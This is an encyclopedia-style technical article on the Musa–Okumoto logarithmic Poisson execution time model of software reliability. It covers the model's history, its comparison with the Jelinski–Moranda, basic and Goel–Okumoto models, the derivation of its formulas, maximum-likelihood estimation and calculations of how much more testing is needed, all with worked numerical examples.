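# The Musa–Okumoto logarithmic Poisson execution time model

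## Failures, execution time and the early models in which the bugs run out

The Musa–Okumoto logarithmic Poisson execution time model, or logarithmic model, describes statistically how often a program fails while developers test and repair it. Musa and Okumoto proposed in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement* (1984) that each failure, once repaired, lowers the rate of further failures by a constant fraction. The expected number of failures then grows logarithmically with the program's total running time and has no upper limit, even though the failure rate tends to zero.

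The best-known earlier models put a ceiling on the number of failures, so a test manager using one can track how many have been found and how many are left before the program is finished. Under the logarithmic model, more failures lie ahead however long testing has gone on, so a decision to release the program has to rest on how rare they have become.

According to Cusick's *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics recommended four models in 1993, including the logarithmic model. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which is about forecasting outages of machine-learning services, still describes the logarithmic model.

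John Musa (1933–2009) was a Bell Laboratories engineer who worked on the Nike Zeus anti-missile project for about fifteen years before taking up software reliability in 1973. According to the University of Memphis' *Kazu Okumoto*, Kazuhira Okumoto had already developed one of the earlier models in his doctoral research at Syracuse University when he joined Bell Laboratories in 1980 and began working with Musa.

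### Failures, faults and the operational profile

In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) follows an American national standard and defines software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A failure occurs when a running program does not behave as its users or customers require. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, divide a program's operation into runs, each of which turns inputs into outputs, and count a failure when the outputs do not conform to the requirements. If the requirements set a deadline, a correct answer that misses it is also a failure.

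Cusick retells a story from a 1976 textbook in which a missile detection system warned its operators of an incoming rocket that turned out to be the rising moon. Nobody can say whether such a program has failed without knowing its exact requirements.

A fault is a defect in a program's instructions that causes a failure, and a repair removes a fault. Programmers use "bug" for both faults and failures, which makes them easy to confuse. A failure happens at a particular moment, but the fault that causes it may have been in the program for years without any effect. Suppose a date routine mishandles 29 February. It may run thousands of times a day, but it causes a failure only when that date comes up. Lyu calls the inputs that trigger a given fault its fail set.

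The fault rate is how often a fault would cause failures if nobody fixed it. It depends on how many inputs are in the fail set and how often users supply them. If a program makes 1,000 runs an hour and one run in 10,000 uses an input in the fail set, the fault rate is 0.1 failures per hour. In an office where those inputs are ten times as common, the same code would have a fault rate of 1 failure per hour.

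A program's operational profile is the set of inputs it receives in use, with the frequency of each. Every failure rate in this field is relative to an operational profile. A rate measured on a different mixture of inputs may not hold for users, so Musa and Ackerman tell testers to choose test cases in proportion to the frequencies in the profile.

### Why Musa measured processor time

Lyu writes that until 1975 everyone who modelled software failures plotted them against calendar time, which doesn't show how long the program ran. If a team runs a program for one hour in the first week and forty hours in the second, failures will probably jump in the second week just because the program ran longer. In 1972 Martin Shooman, one of the pioneers, tried to deal with this by modelling how the number of people on a project rose and fell, but he needed different curves for different projects. The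 same year Norman Schneidewind, another pioneer, recommended that analysts try several functions and keep whichever fitted the project.

In *A theory of software reliability and its application*, Musa (1975) replaced calendar time with execution time, τ, the time the processor spends running the program. He later argued in *Software Reliability Modeling* that the stress that causes failures depends on processor time and is not closely related to calendar time. Using execution time removed the effect of uneven program use, so one form of model could serve many projects. Lyu reports that predictions also improved.

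Managers still needed dates, and Musa told Cusick that the state of the art at the time was basically guessing when the software would be ready. His 1975 theory therefore had one part that calculated the execution time needed to reach a reliability goal and another that converted it into calendar time for scheduling. He claimed that, as far as he knew, he was the first to use such a model to manage an industrial project in progress.

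Execution time also has drawbacks. A faster processor completes more runs in an hour, so failure rates measured in execution time hold for only one processor speed. Execution time can also be hard to measure on large systems. Musa and Ackerman suggest counting commands or transactions and multiplying by the average processor time each one takes. Lyu accepts transactions or test cases themselves as units. The general term for all of these is exposure, the amount of use over which one counts failures.

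### Failures as a Poisson process

A program is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always gives the same result. Its failures can still be treated as random, because nobody knows where the faults are or which input will come next. With an enormous number of possible inputs, the times at which users encounter faults look like the times at which telephone calls reach a switchboard. Schneidewind told Cusick that many experts objected to this treatment because programs are deterministic, and that contractors objected that their software did not fail.

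The standard model of such events is the Poisson process, in which events occur one at a time and the counts in separate intervals are independent. The mean value function μ(τ) is the expected number of failures by execution time τ. Its slope, the failure intensity λ(τ), is the expected number of failures per unit of execution time at τ. The initial failure intensity, λ0, is the value of λ when observation begins, and the failure intensity objective is the value at which testing may stop.

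If nobody repairs the program and its operational profile does not change, the intensity is constant and μ(τ) = λτ. Musa and Ackerman give the example of firmware in a computer terminal. Repairs should reduce the intensity, making the process nonhomogeneous, which means that its average rate changes over time.

For any interval, let Δμ be the increase in μ across it. The number of failures in the interval follows the Poisson distribution with mean Δμ:

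P(k failures) = (Δμ)^k exp(−Δμ) / k!

Setting k to zero gives the probability of no failure, exp(−Δμ). Suppose μ is 40 after 20 hours of execution and 40.5 after 21. Then Δμ is 0.5, and the chance of no failure in that hour is exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance of exactly one failure and a 9 per cent chance of more. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses the same formula for the chance that a program runs through its warranty period without a failure. When the intensity is constant, Δμ is λτ, and the formula becomes exp(−λτ), which is used in hardware reliability.

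The independence assumption is open to some doubt because, for example, one fault may prevent the program from reaching code that contains others. Lyu grants this but considers the effect minor by the time a whole system is under test, and cites a 1979 study in which Musa looked for correlations in the failure data of 15 projects and found no significant ones.

### Jelinski–Moranda, Musa's basic model and Goel–Okumoto

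Specifying μ(τ) makes a Poisson process a model of a particular situation. Three well-known models developed between 1972 and 1979 use the same curve for μ(τ).

Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda, of the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, presented theirs in November 1971 and published it in 1972. (Shooman reached an equivalent model independently.) In the restatement that Jelinski and Moranda (1980), in *Metrics of Software Quality*, give, a finished program starts with N faults, and each adds the same amount φ to the failure rate. After i − 1 repairs the rate is

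φ(N − i + 1)

and it stays there until the next failure. Plotted against time, the rate is a staircase with steps of equal height and, on average, of growing length.

If N = 100 and φ = 0.1 per hour, the program starts out failing 10 times an hour, so the first failure comes after six minutes on average. The average wait rises to 12 minutes when 50 faults are left and to 10 hours when only one is left. Finding all 100 faults takes about 52 hours of execution on average, and the last fault accounts for nearly a fifth of that.

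Jelinski and Moranda mention an observation, from several bodies of data, that programmers make about two errors per hundred instructions. This could supply a figure for N, since a program of 5,000 instructions would then start with about 100 errors. They also warn against applying the model to a program that is still growing. Several people had tried this, without success, on programs whose failure rate was rising because new code kept coming in.

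The model requires every repair to be immediate and perfect. Musa's 1975 model, now usually called the basic model, allows for repairs that miss the fault or introduce a new one. It does this with a fault reduction factor, the ratio of net faults removed to failures observed. With a factor of 0.95, removing 100 faults takes about 105 failures. The total in the basic model, ν0, is therefore the expected number of failures in unlimited execution time, which need not equal the number of faults.

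Musa also broke φ down into quantities an engineer could estimate before testing. Pai (2002) explains in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that φ is the number of times the processor could run straight through the program per unit of execution time, multiplied by the average number of failures per remaining fault in one such pass. Musa and Ackerman consider this link to measurable properties of the program the basic model's main advantage.

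Amrit Goel and Okumoto published their model in 1979, drawing on Okumoto's work at Syracuse. They assumed that the expected number of failures in a short interval is proportional to the expected number of faults still undetected, and they modeled failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process from the start.

Pai sets out the equations of all three models and concludes that they are mathematically the same. The models differ, however, in the meaning of the total. For Jelinski and Moranda, N is a fixed number, so a program with 100 faults can fail at most 100 times. For Goel and Okumoto, the total is an average. If it is 100, the actual number varies from one program to another with a standard deviation of 10. The models also differ in whether past failures affect the failure rate. Suppose a program with the numbers above has failed only 50 times in its first 10 hours, when about 63 failures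 were expected. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, 50 faults remain and the failure rate is 5 per hour. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the intensity depends only on time and is 3.7 per hour. Lyu nonetheless considers the models indistinguishable for practical purposes.

### Equal faults and the straight line

All three models treat faults as equal in size, meaning they have the same fault rate. As Lyu points out, this does not require users to supply all inputs equally often, though it is commonly misread that way. A fault triggered by many rare inputs can have the same rate as one triggered by a few common ones.

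If faults are equal, each repair takes the same amount off the failure intensity. A graph of intensity against expected failures is then a straight line, which starts at λ0 and reaches zero at ν0:

λ = λ0(1 − μ/ν0)

Because λ is the slope of μ, this is the same as

dμ/dτ = (λ0/ν0)(ν0 − μ)

The quantity ν0 − μ is the number of failures still to come. It shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and so it decays exponentially. Starting from μ = 0 at τ = 0, the solution is

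μ(τ) = ν0(1 − exp(−λ0τ/ν0))

λ(τ) = λ0 exp(−λ0τ/ν0)

With λ0 = 10 failures per hour and ν0 = 100, the basic model gives the following figures. The last column is exp(−Δμ) for the interval from the time shown to infinity.

| Execution time (hours) | Expected failures so far | Failure intensity (per hour) | Expected failures to come | Chance of no further failure, ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
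| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 3.7 | 36.8 | practically 0 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 1.35 | 13.5 | practically 0 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 99.3 | 0.067 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 100 | 99.995 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 99.5% |

About 63 of the 100 failures come in the first 10 hours, and practically all of them by 100 hours. At 50 hours there is an even chance that the program will never fail again, and at 100 hours this is nearly certain. That conclusion follows from the model and these parameters, but it is a very strong one to draw from 100 hours of running.

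Bev Littlewood, a mathematician at the City University in London, and Ariela Sofer of George Washington University tested the Jelinski–Moranda model on failure records that Musa had collected. On almost every data set, the model made the program look more reliable than it was. *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* describes their estimates of N by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For the program Musa labelled System 3, from the 25th failure onwards, the estimate of N equalled the number of failures already seen. Each new estimate therefore implied that no faults remained, yet the program kept failing. The same thing happened with System 40 between the 76th failure and the 99th. For System 5, the estimate of N was infinite for the first 150 failures because the record showed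 no improvement to extrapolate from.

Estimates of N are poor partly because the failures seen so far lie along the upper left part of the line, while N is the point where the line would meet the horizontal axis. A small error in the slope moves that point a long way. Littlewood and Sofer admit that this does not explain why the estimates tend to be too low. They attribute much of the problem to maximum likelihood. Their Bayesian version, which averages over the plausible values of λ0 and φ, predicted better on every data set they compared.

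They also doubted the assumption that all faults are equal. Even when a repair has certainly worked, nobody knows whether it removed a large fault or a small one.

Lyu partly defends the equal-fault curve. If one expands the exact mean value function of any finite set of faults around the average fault rate, the leading term is the exponential curve of the basic model, whatever the individual rates are. Lyu thinks this helps explain why the curve has worked so well in practice. But the next term grows with the variance of the fault rates, so the defence is weakest where faults differ most. Musa and Ackerman recommend the opposite assumption, on which the logarithmic model rests, for programs with a very uneven operational profile.

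### Finite-failure and infinite-failure models

In 1983 Musa and Okumoto proposed a classification of software reliability models that, among other things, separates finite-failure models from infinite-failure models. In a finite-failure model, μ(τ) approaches a limit as execution time increases indefinitely. The three models of the 1970s are all of this kind, with ν0 (or N) as the limit. In an infinite-failure model, μ(τ) grows without bound.

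The failure intensity can tend to zero whether the expected total number of failures is finite or infinite. The total depends on how fast the intensity falls. In the basic model it falls exponentially, so the expected total is finite even over unlimited time. An intensity of 1/τ falls more slowly. It produces 2.3 expected failures between hour 1 and hour 10, another 2.3 between hour 10 and hour 100, and another 2.3 with each further tenfold increase in execution time, so the total grows without limit.

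Even a single fault can cause an unlimited number of failures if nobody repairs it. The unrepaired terminal firmware, for example, follows μ(τ) = λτ, which has no upper limit.

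## The 1984 model derived and worked through

Musa and Okumoto kept the Poisson process of the earlier models but dropped the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate. That assumption is least plausible for a program whose users run a few functions constantly and the rest rarely.

Suppose an invoicing program makes 999 runs an hour: 900 print an invoice, 90 correct one and 9 cancel one. Each of these functions contains one fault, which makes one in every hundred of its runs fail. The printing fault then has a fault rate of 9 failures per hour, the correction fault 0.9 and the cancellation fault 0.09, so their first failures occur on average after 7 minutes, 67 minutes and 11 hours. If programmers repair each fault as it appears, the first repair will probably lower the failure intensity by 9 failures per hour, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.09. In an office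 that used the three functions equally often, the same faults would each have a rate of 3.33 failures per hour, and every repair would lower the failure intensity by the same amount.

Heavy use of a function makes its faults large and reveals them early, so testers tend to repair the large faults first, and later repairs gain less. But the correction fault has a 1 in 11 chance of causing a failure before the printing fault does. An uneven operational profile still makes large differences between faults likely, which is why Musa and Ackerman prefer the logarithmic model for such profiles.

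The idea that early repairs improve reliability the most was familiar by 1984. Moranda had built it into a model in 1975, and Lyu points out that it also follows from the Bayesian models that Littlewood and others had been developing since 1973.

### The assumptions

Unequal faults imply that the gains from repair shrink, but they leave open how fast. In the invoicing program each gain is a tenth of the one before. In another program the gains might shrink quickly at first and then hardly at all. Musa and Okumoto settled on an exponential decline, and their model rests on four assumptions:

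- The operational profile stays the same throughout.
- Every failure leads to an attempt to correct the fault behind it. The attempt may be imperfect. It may also come late, as long as nobody counts repeats of the same failure in the meantime.
- Failures form a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, with none at τ = 0.
- The failure intensity falls exponentially with the expected number of failures.

The basic model shares the first three. The fourth takes the place of its straight line:

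λ = λ0 exp(−θμ)

The decay parameter θ sets how much each expected failure lowers the failure intensity. If θ is 0.02, each expected failure multiplies the current intensity by exp(−0.02), or about 0.980, a cut of about 2 per cent.

Musa and Ackerman describe the assumption differently, saying that the improvement from each correction declines exponentially, on average, as corrections accumulate. This is weaker than the formula. Suppose the improvement per expected failure starts at 0.2 failures per hour and declines with θ = 0.02. Over an unlimited number of failures, the improvements add up to 0.2/0.02, or 10 failures per hour. If the program starts at 12 per hour, 2 per hour will remain however many repairs its programmers make. If it starts at 8 per hour, the intensity reaches zero after about 80 expected failures, so the model has a ceiling. The intensity keeps falling towards zero without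 reaching it only if the program starts at exactly 10 per hour. The formula assumes this case, so the absence of a ceiling depends on more than later repairs gaining less.

### From the assumption to the logarithm

Because the failure intensity is the slope of the mean value function, the fourth assumption is a differential equation:

dμ/dτ = λ0 exp(−θμ)

Multiplying both sides by exp(θμ) gives

exp(θμ) dμ/dτ = λ0

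The left side is the slope of exp(θμ)/θ, so that quantity rises at the constant rate λ0. At τ = 0 no failures have occurred, μ is zero and the quantity equals 1/θ. At any later time, then,

exp(θμ)/θ = 1/θ + λ0τ

Multiplying by θ and taking natural logarithms gives the mean value function:

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θτ)

The same step shows that exp(θμ) equals 1 + λ0θτ. Since λ is λ0 divided by exp(θμ), the failure intensity is

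λ(τ) = λ0/(1 + λ0θτ)

As execution time grows, the denominator grows without limit and the intensity tends to zero. The expected number of failures, however, passes every number one cares to name. It reaches k at

τ = (exp(θk) − 1)/(λ0θ)

which is a finite time for any k, though it may be a very long one.

In both the basic model and the logarithmic model, programmers learn about faults only through failures, so repairs become rarer as the program improves. Each repair in the basic model lowers the failure intensity by a fixed amount, which is a growing share of what remains, and the last repair brings it to zero. In the logarithmic model, every repair removes the same share of the remaining intensity, so it never reaches zero and further failures are always possible.

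Turning the second formula upside down makes it easier to use:

1/λ = 1/λ0 + θτ

The reciprocal of the intensity, which is roughly the average wait for the next failure, increases along a straight line. (The true average wait is slightly longer, because the expected number of failures goes on rising during the wait and the intensity goes on falling. For θ = 0.02 the difference is about 2 per cent.)

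The formulas also hold if the clock starts partway through testing. If observation begins after 100 hours, the intensity at 100 hours becomes the new λ0, and θ stays the same. A team that kept no records in the first weeks can therefore still use the model.

The chance of getting through a further period s without a failure follows from the Poisson formula. It is exp(−Δμ), which in this model becomes

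((1 + λ0θτ)/(1 + λ0θ(τ + s)))^(1/θ)

Under the logarithmic model, the probability that a program runs without failure for a further execution time s after any time τ goes to zero as s grows, so another failure is certain eventually. In the basic model, this probability levels off above zero.

### A program that starts at 10 failures an hour

Let λ0 be 10 failures per hour and θ be 0.02. Then λ0θ is 0.2 per hour, and the formulas reduce to

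μ(τ) = 50 ln(1 + 0.2τ)

λ(τ) = 50/(τ + 5)

The table compares these with the basic model from the previous section, which also starts at 10 failures per hour and has a total of 100.

| Execution time (hours) | Expected failures, logarithmic model | Failure intensity, logarithmic model (per hour) | Expected failures, basic model | Failure intensity, basic model (per hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
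| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 55 | 3.3 | 63 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 152 | 0.48 | 99.995 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 0.050 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 0.0050 | 100 | practically 0 |

In the logarithmic model, increasing execution time from 10 hours to 100 adds 97 expected failures, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 113, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 115. Every further tenfold increase in time adds (ln 10)/θ, or 115. Each step takes ten times as much execution time as the one before and, late in testing, reduces failure intensity tenfold.

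The two models behave much alike at first. Each early repair lowers the failure intensity by about 0.2 failures per hour in the logarithmic model and 0.1 in the basic model, so the logarithmic model has the lower intensity for about the first 12 hours. During the first 30 hours the expected counts never differ by more than 9 failures, and a Poisson count of this size varies by about 8 by chance, so a single record of those hours would hardly separate the models. Between hour 30 and hour 100, however, the basic model gives 5 more failures and the logarithmic model gives 55. By hour 100 the failure intensity is about a thousand times as high in the logarithmic model as in the basic one.

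A manager who trusted the basic model at 30 hours, with 95 failures seen, would expect only 5 more. Under the logarithmic model, the count would pass 100 two hours later and keep rising.

Reliability improves slowly after that. Even at 1,000 hours, the average wait for a failure is about 20 hours, so the program has a 61 per cent chance of running for the next 10 hours without one but less than a 1 per cent chance of running for the next 100.

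The lack of a ceiling matters less for the count itself. On one processor running continuously, the expected number of failures reaches 500 after about 110,000 hours, or more than 12 years, and 1,000 after 2.4 billion hours, or 277,000 years. Execution time adds up over every processor that runs the program. With 10,000 copies running continuously and every repair applied to all of them, the expected number would reach 1,000 after about 28 years.

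People sometimes call this an infinite-faults model. Colorado State University (2020) calls that name misleading in its course slides on software reliability, since the model applies as long as the expected number of failures is smaller than the program's initial number of faults, which is practically always the case. A program with 1,000 faults could follow the logarithmic curve for a very long time before the shortage of faults became noticeable.

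### What λ0 and θ mean

The initial failure intensity λ0 has the same meaning as in the basic model, but Musa and Ackerman add that its value will usually differ between the two models. Both curves are fitted to the same observed failures, and the logarithmic curve bends more sharply at the start, so it tends to start higher. The table uses the same value for both only to simplify the comparison.

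λ0 depends on the unit of time and on the processor's speed. The decay parameter θ is a pure number, a fraction per failure, so a change of clock or of processor leaves it as it was. In the example, the intensity halves with every 35 expected failures and falls to a tenth with every 115. The first halving takes 5 hours of execution, the second takes 10, the third 20 and the fourth 40.

In the long run θ matters far more than λ0. When λ0θτ is large, the intensity is close to 1/(θτ), which doesn't depend on λ0. A program that started at 100 failures per hour instead of 10 would have practically the same intensity after 10,000 hours, 0.0050 per hour. It would have failed about 115 more times by then, and that difference would barely grow afterwards. Halving θ to 0.01, which represents less effective repairs, doubles the intensity at 10,000 hours to 0.0100 and raises the expected count from 380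 to 691. The intensity would remain about twice as high from then on.

Other authors write β0 for 1/θ and β1 for λ0θ. In the example, β0 is 50 failures and β1 is 0.2 per hour.

Both parameters describe the curve well enough, but they are harder to connect with the program. An engineer can estimate the basic model's parameters before testing but has no equally direct method for θ. The Colorado State slides say that the logarithmic model's parameters have no simple interpretation, although they mention a later attempt by Malaiya and Denton to provide one.

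The curve was already well known outside computing. In the 1890s the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly as K/(t + c), where t is the time since the main shock and K and c are constants. The failure intensity in the example has this form, with K = 50 and c = 5 hours.

### Moranda's geometric model

Moranda had arrived at much the same behaviour nine years earlier with his geometric model, a modification of the model he and Jelinski had published in 1972. In *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, written for the United States Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, Farr (1983) distinguishes the geometric model from those he describes earlier because it assumes neither that the number of errors is fixed and finite nor that all errors are equally likely to appear.

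The failure rate starts at a constant D and stays there until the first failure. Each failure then multiplies it by a constant φ between 0 and 1. While the program waits for its i-th failure, the rate is

Dφ^(i − 1)

Like the rate in the Jelinski–Moranda model, this rate drops at each failure. The first drop is D(1 − φ), and each later drop is φ times the one before. Between failures the rate is constant, so each wait follows an exponential distribution, and the average wait grows by a factor of 1/φ after each failure. With D = 10 failures per hour and φ = 0.98, the average wait is 6 minutes for the first failure, 16 minutes for the 50th and 44 minutes for the 100th.

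According to Farr, the model's premise is that a program is never completely free of errors, because corrections introduce new ones. The model therefore gives no estimate of how many errors are left. What it gives instead is a "purification level", the share of the original failure rate that repairs have removed. (Moranda's name for the model was "geometric de-eutrophication", after the cleaning of a lake that excess nutrients have choked.) After n failures the level is

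1 − φ^n

With φ = 0.98, it is 90 per cent after 114 failures and 99 per cent after 228, and it reaches 100 per cent only in the limit. Farr also describes a modification by Lipow in which the rate changes only between testing intervals, depending on how many errors have been found by then. This suits a project that collects failure reports and installs the repairs in batches.

Another of Moranda's models, the geometric Poisson, has a finite expected total of failures because its decline is tied to testing periods rather than to failures. He designed it for projects that report failures once a day or once a week. The expected number of failures in each period is φ times that in the period before, however many failures actually occur. If the first period brings 10 expected failures and φ is 0.9, the expected total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100, even though Farr lists an infinite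 number of errors among this model's assumptions as well. Farr shows that for equal testing periods the model is equivalent to the Goel–Okumoto model, which also has a ceiling on expected failures.

The failure rate falls by a constant fraction with each failure, so it falls more slowly as failures become rare, and the expected total number of failures grows without limit. If the rate fell by a constant fraction each day instead, it would keep falling by that fraction even after failures had become rare.

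Moranda's models also have a variant for programs that never become arbitrarily reliable. Tian (2023), in *Reliability Models*, gives its failure rate as

λ0φ^(i − 1) + c

The constant c is a floor on the failure rate. If c is 0.01 per hour in a program that starts at about 10 failures per hour, it makes up half of the failure rate after some 345 failures. Further repairs then achieve little, and failures continue at about one per 100 hours. Similarly, a program that starts at 12 failures per hour has a floor of 2 per hour if repairs can remove only 10. Such a floor could represent faults that nobody intends to repair, or a steady supply of new ones.

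### Expected failures and actual failures

Tian describes Moranda's geometric model as closely related to the logarithmic model. With D = λ0 and φ = exp(−θ), the two give almost the same average curve. In the example, the geometric model reaches the 55th failure after about 9.9 hours on average and the 152nd after about 99 hours, compared with 10 and 100 hours in the logarithmic model.

Moranda's model and the logarithmic model differ in what lowers the failure rate. In Moranda's model, each actual failure lowers it. In the logarithmic model, the rate depends on μ, the expected number of failures, which depends only on execution time. Saying that each repaired failure cuts the rate by a constant fraction therefore describes Moranda's model literally, but is only a convenient shorthand for the logarithmic model.

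Li (2023), in *A Study on Markov Process Modeling for Software Reliability Assessment*, classifies Moranda's model as a pure birth process, which counts up one event at a time at a rate that depends on the count so far. The rate of a Poisson process may change with time, but it does not depend on the count.

Suppose two test teams each run the example program for 10 hours, over which 55 failures are expected. By chance, one team sees 65 failures and the other sees 45.

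| | Team with 65 failures | Team with 45 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate at 10 hours, Moranda's model (per hour) | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Failure intensity at 10 hours, logarithmic model (per hour) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Expected failures in the next 10 hours, Moranda's model | 22 | 30 |
| Expected failures in the next 10 hours, logarithmic model | 26 | 26 |

In Moranda's model, the unlucky team has made more repairs and now has the better program, so its excess of 20 failures should shrink to about 12 over the next 10 hours. In the logarithmic model, earlier bad luck does not affect later failures, so the expected excess stays at 20. The Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models differ in the same way.

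Over a long period this greatly affects how much the count can vary. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and Li sees no apparent empirical reason for this property. At 10,000 hours the logarithmic model gives 380 expected failures with a standard deviation of 19.5, and the standard deviation keeps growing. In Moranda's model, an early chance excess or shortfall in failures tends to be offset later, and the standard deviation levels off near the square root of 1/(2θ), which is 5.

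Moranda's version is closer to what happens when programmers repair a program, since they can't repair a fault until it has caused a failure. The Poisson version is easier to handle, because one formula for μ(τ) gives the distribution of the number of failures over any interval. In practice the contrast is less sharp than the example of the two teams suggests. The teams would not know that λ0 was 10 and θ was 0.02, so each would have to estimate both from its own failures, and the team with 65 failures would probably arrive at a different curve from the team with 45.

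## Estimating the model and deciding when to stop testing

A test team estimates λ0 and θ from the times at which the program failed, then works out how much more testing the program needs.

### Maximum likelihood

The usual method is maximum likelihood. The algebra is easier with two combinations of the parameters:

a = 1/θ

b = λ0θ

The model's formulas then become μ(τ) = a ln(1 + bτ) and λ(τ) = ab/(1 + bτ). The value of b determines how sharply the curve bends, and a determines its height.

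Suppose the program has failed n times, at execution times t1 to tn, and testing has run until time T. The chance of a failure within a very short interval around ti is proportional to λ(ti). The chance of no failures at any other time is exp(−μ(T)). Multiplying these gives the likelihood, which Ruggeri and Sivaganesan (2005), in *On Modeling Change Points in Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, state for any process of this kind:

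L = λ(t1) · λ(t2) · … · λ(tn) · exp(−μ(T))

For the logarithmic model, its logarithm is

ln L = n ln a + n ln b − Σ ln(1 + b·ti) − a ln(1 + bT)

At the maximum, the slope of ln L is zero in both directions. Setting the slope with respect to a to zero gives

a = n/ln(1 + bT)

This means that μ(T) = n, so the fitted curve always passes through the observed number of failures at the end of the record. Setting the slope with respect to b to zero gives

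n/b − Σ ti/(1 + b·ti) − aT/(1 + bT) = 0

The first two terms combine, because 1/b − ti/(1 + b·ti) equals 1/[b(1 + b·ti)]. Substituting for a leaves one equation with one unknown:

(1/b)·Σ 1/(1 + b·ti) = nT/[(1 + bT)·ln(1 + bT)]

No formula solves this equation for b, so a computer has to search for the value, usually by improving a first guess step by step. Earlier researchers had trouble finding first guesses that worked. *A Standardized Software Reliability Measurement Methodology* (Stanko, 1991), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, follows the recommendation in a 1987 textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto to start from 1/T.

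For example, suppose a program fails after 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 17 hours of execution, and the record ends at 20 hours. Three trial values of b give:

| b (per hour) | Left side | Right side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16.30 | 14.88 |
| 0.50 | 6.07 | 6.07 |
| 1.00 | 2.11 | 2.50 |

The two sides are equal at b = 0.50 per hour. Then a = 8/ln 11 = 3.34, so θ = 0.30 and λ0 = 1.67 failures per hour. Each expected failure lowers the intensity by about 26 per cent, and by 20 hours it has fallen to 0.15 failures per hour, or about one every 6.6 hours.

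The three hours without failures at the end of the record lower the predicted failure intensity. The R function *musa.okumoto* solves the same equation but leaves those hours out, because it sets T to the time of the last failure. Setting T to 17 hours would raise the predicted intensity at 20 hours from 0.15 to 0.18 per hour.

The arithmetic is easy once the failure times are known, but Stanko found that they often weren't. The Air Force gave him failure records from 17 weapon systems, none of which included the length of the tests. He found enough additional information to use five of the systems. The records for one listed 1,465 failures by date only, so he assigned each failure a random time within that day's testing.

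### When the record shows no growth

If b is very small, the left side of the equation exceeds the right side by about n(T/2 − t̄), where t̄ is the average failure time. If t̄ is less than T/2, the likelihood rises as b increases from zero, and the best fit has a positive b. Failures at a constant rate would be spread evenly over the record and their average time would be about T/2, so an earlier average means that failures have become rarer.

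If t̄ is T/2 or more, the best fit is θ = 0, a constant failure rate of n/T, unless the failures are bunched heavily at both ends of the record. In the example, t̄ is 6.2 hours, below the T/2 of 10. If the same gaps had come in reverse order, with failures at 3, 8, 12, 15, 16, 18, 19 and 19.5 hours, t̄ would be 13.8 hours and the fitted rate a constant 0.4 per hour. A negative θ would fit that record better, but it would mean that failure intensity increases with use, contrary to the model's assumptions.

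An average slightly below T/2 may be due to chance. The Laplace trend test allows for this by dividing t̄ − T/2 by T/√(12n), the standard deviation of t̄ when the rate is constant. In the example this gives −1.87, and a program with a constant rate would produce a value that low only about 3 per cent of the time. In *Optimal properties of the Laplace trend test for soft-reliability models*, Gaudoin (1992) studied the test under five models, including the logarithmic one, and proved that it has excellent properties for detecting growth, particularly under Poisson models.

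Even when reliability is growing, eight failures provide little information about how fast. The 95 per cent range for b is from practically 0 to about 8 per hour. At the low end, the program would be failing 0.4 times an hour with no improvement expected, and at the high end, 0.08 times an hour.

### How much more testing

Let λP be the present failure intensity and λF the failure intensity objective. Because λ = λ0 exp(−θμ), the ratio λP/λF equals exp(θΔμ), where Δμ is the expected number of failures between now and the objective. Taking logarithms gives

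Δμ = (1/θ)·ln(λP/λF)

The reciprocal of the intensity rises by θ per hour, so the further execution time is

Δτ = (1/θ)·(1/λF − 1/λP)

The corresponding formulas for the basic model are

Δμ = (ν0/λ0)·(λP − λF)

Δτ = (ν0/λ0)·ln(λP/λF)

The table applies both pairs of formulas to a program that now fails once an hour. It uses θ = 0.02 for the logarithmic model, and λ0 = 10 per hour and ν0 = 100 for the basic model.

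| Objective (failures per hour) | Further failures, logarithmic model | Further hours, logarithmic model | Further failures, basic model | Further hours, basic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 115 | 450 | 9.0 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 4,950 | 9.9 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 345 | 49,950 | 9.99 | 69 |

The team would need two days of continuous running on one processor to reach 0.01 failures per hour according to the basic model, and almost seven months according to the logarithmic model. Ten processors would cut the seven months to three weeks, but the programmers would still have about 230 failures to deal with.

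The two models also give very different answers when both are fitted to the eight failures above, so the difference does not come just from the parameters chosen for the table. For the basic model, maximum likelihood gives λ0 = 1.10 per hour and ν0 = 8.7. The record is only 12 per cent more probable under the fitted logarithmic model than under the fitted basic one. But reaching 0.01 failures per hour would take another 312 hours and 9 failures under the logarithmic model, and another 17 hours and less than one failure under the basic model. The release date therefore depends on which model the team chooses, and these data provide almost no basis for that choice.

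### Musa and Ackerman's procedure

In 1989, Musa and Ackerman turned these calculations into a procedure for test managers. Before testing, the team defines what counts as a failure, with several severity classes if necessary. It also specifies the operational profile, a failure intensity objective, and the confidence it wants in having met that objective. During testing, it records, at least roughly, the execution time between failures. It stops when the chosen model shows that the failure intensity has reached the objective with the required confidence. The method needs enough failures for statistical analysis, so they suggest applying it only to fairly large components, such as one with 5,000 lines of code and five faults per thousand lines.

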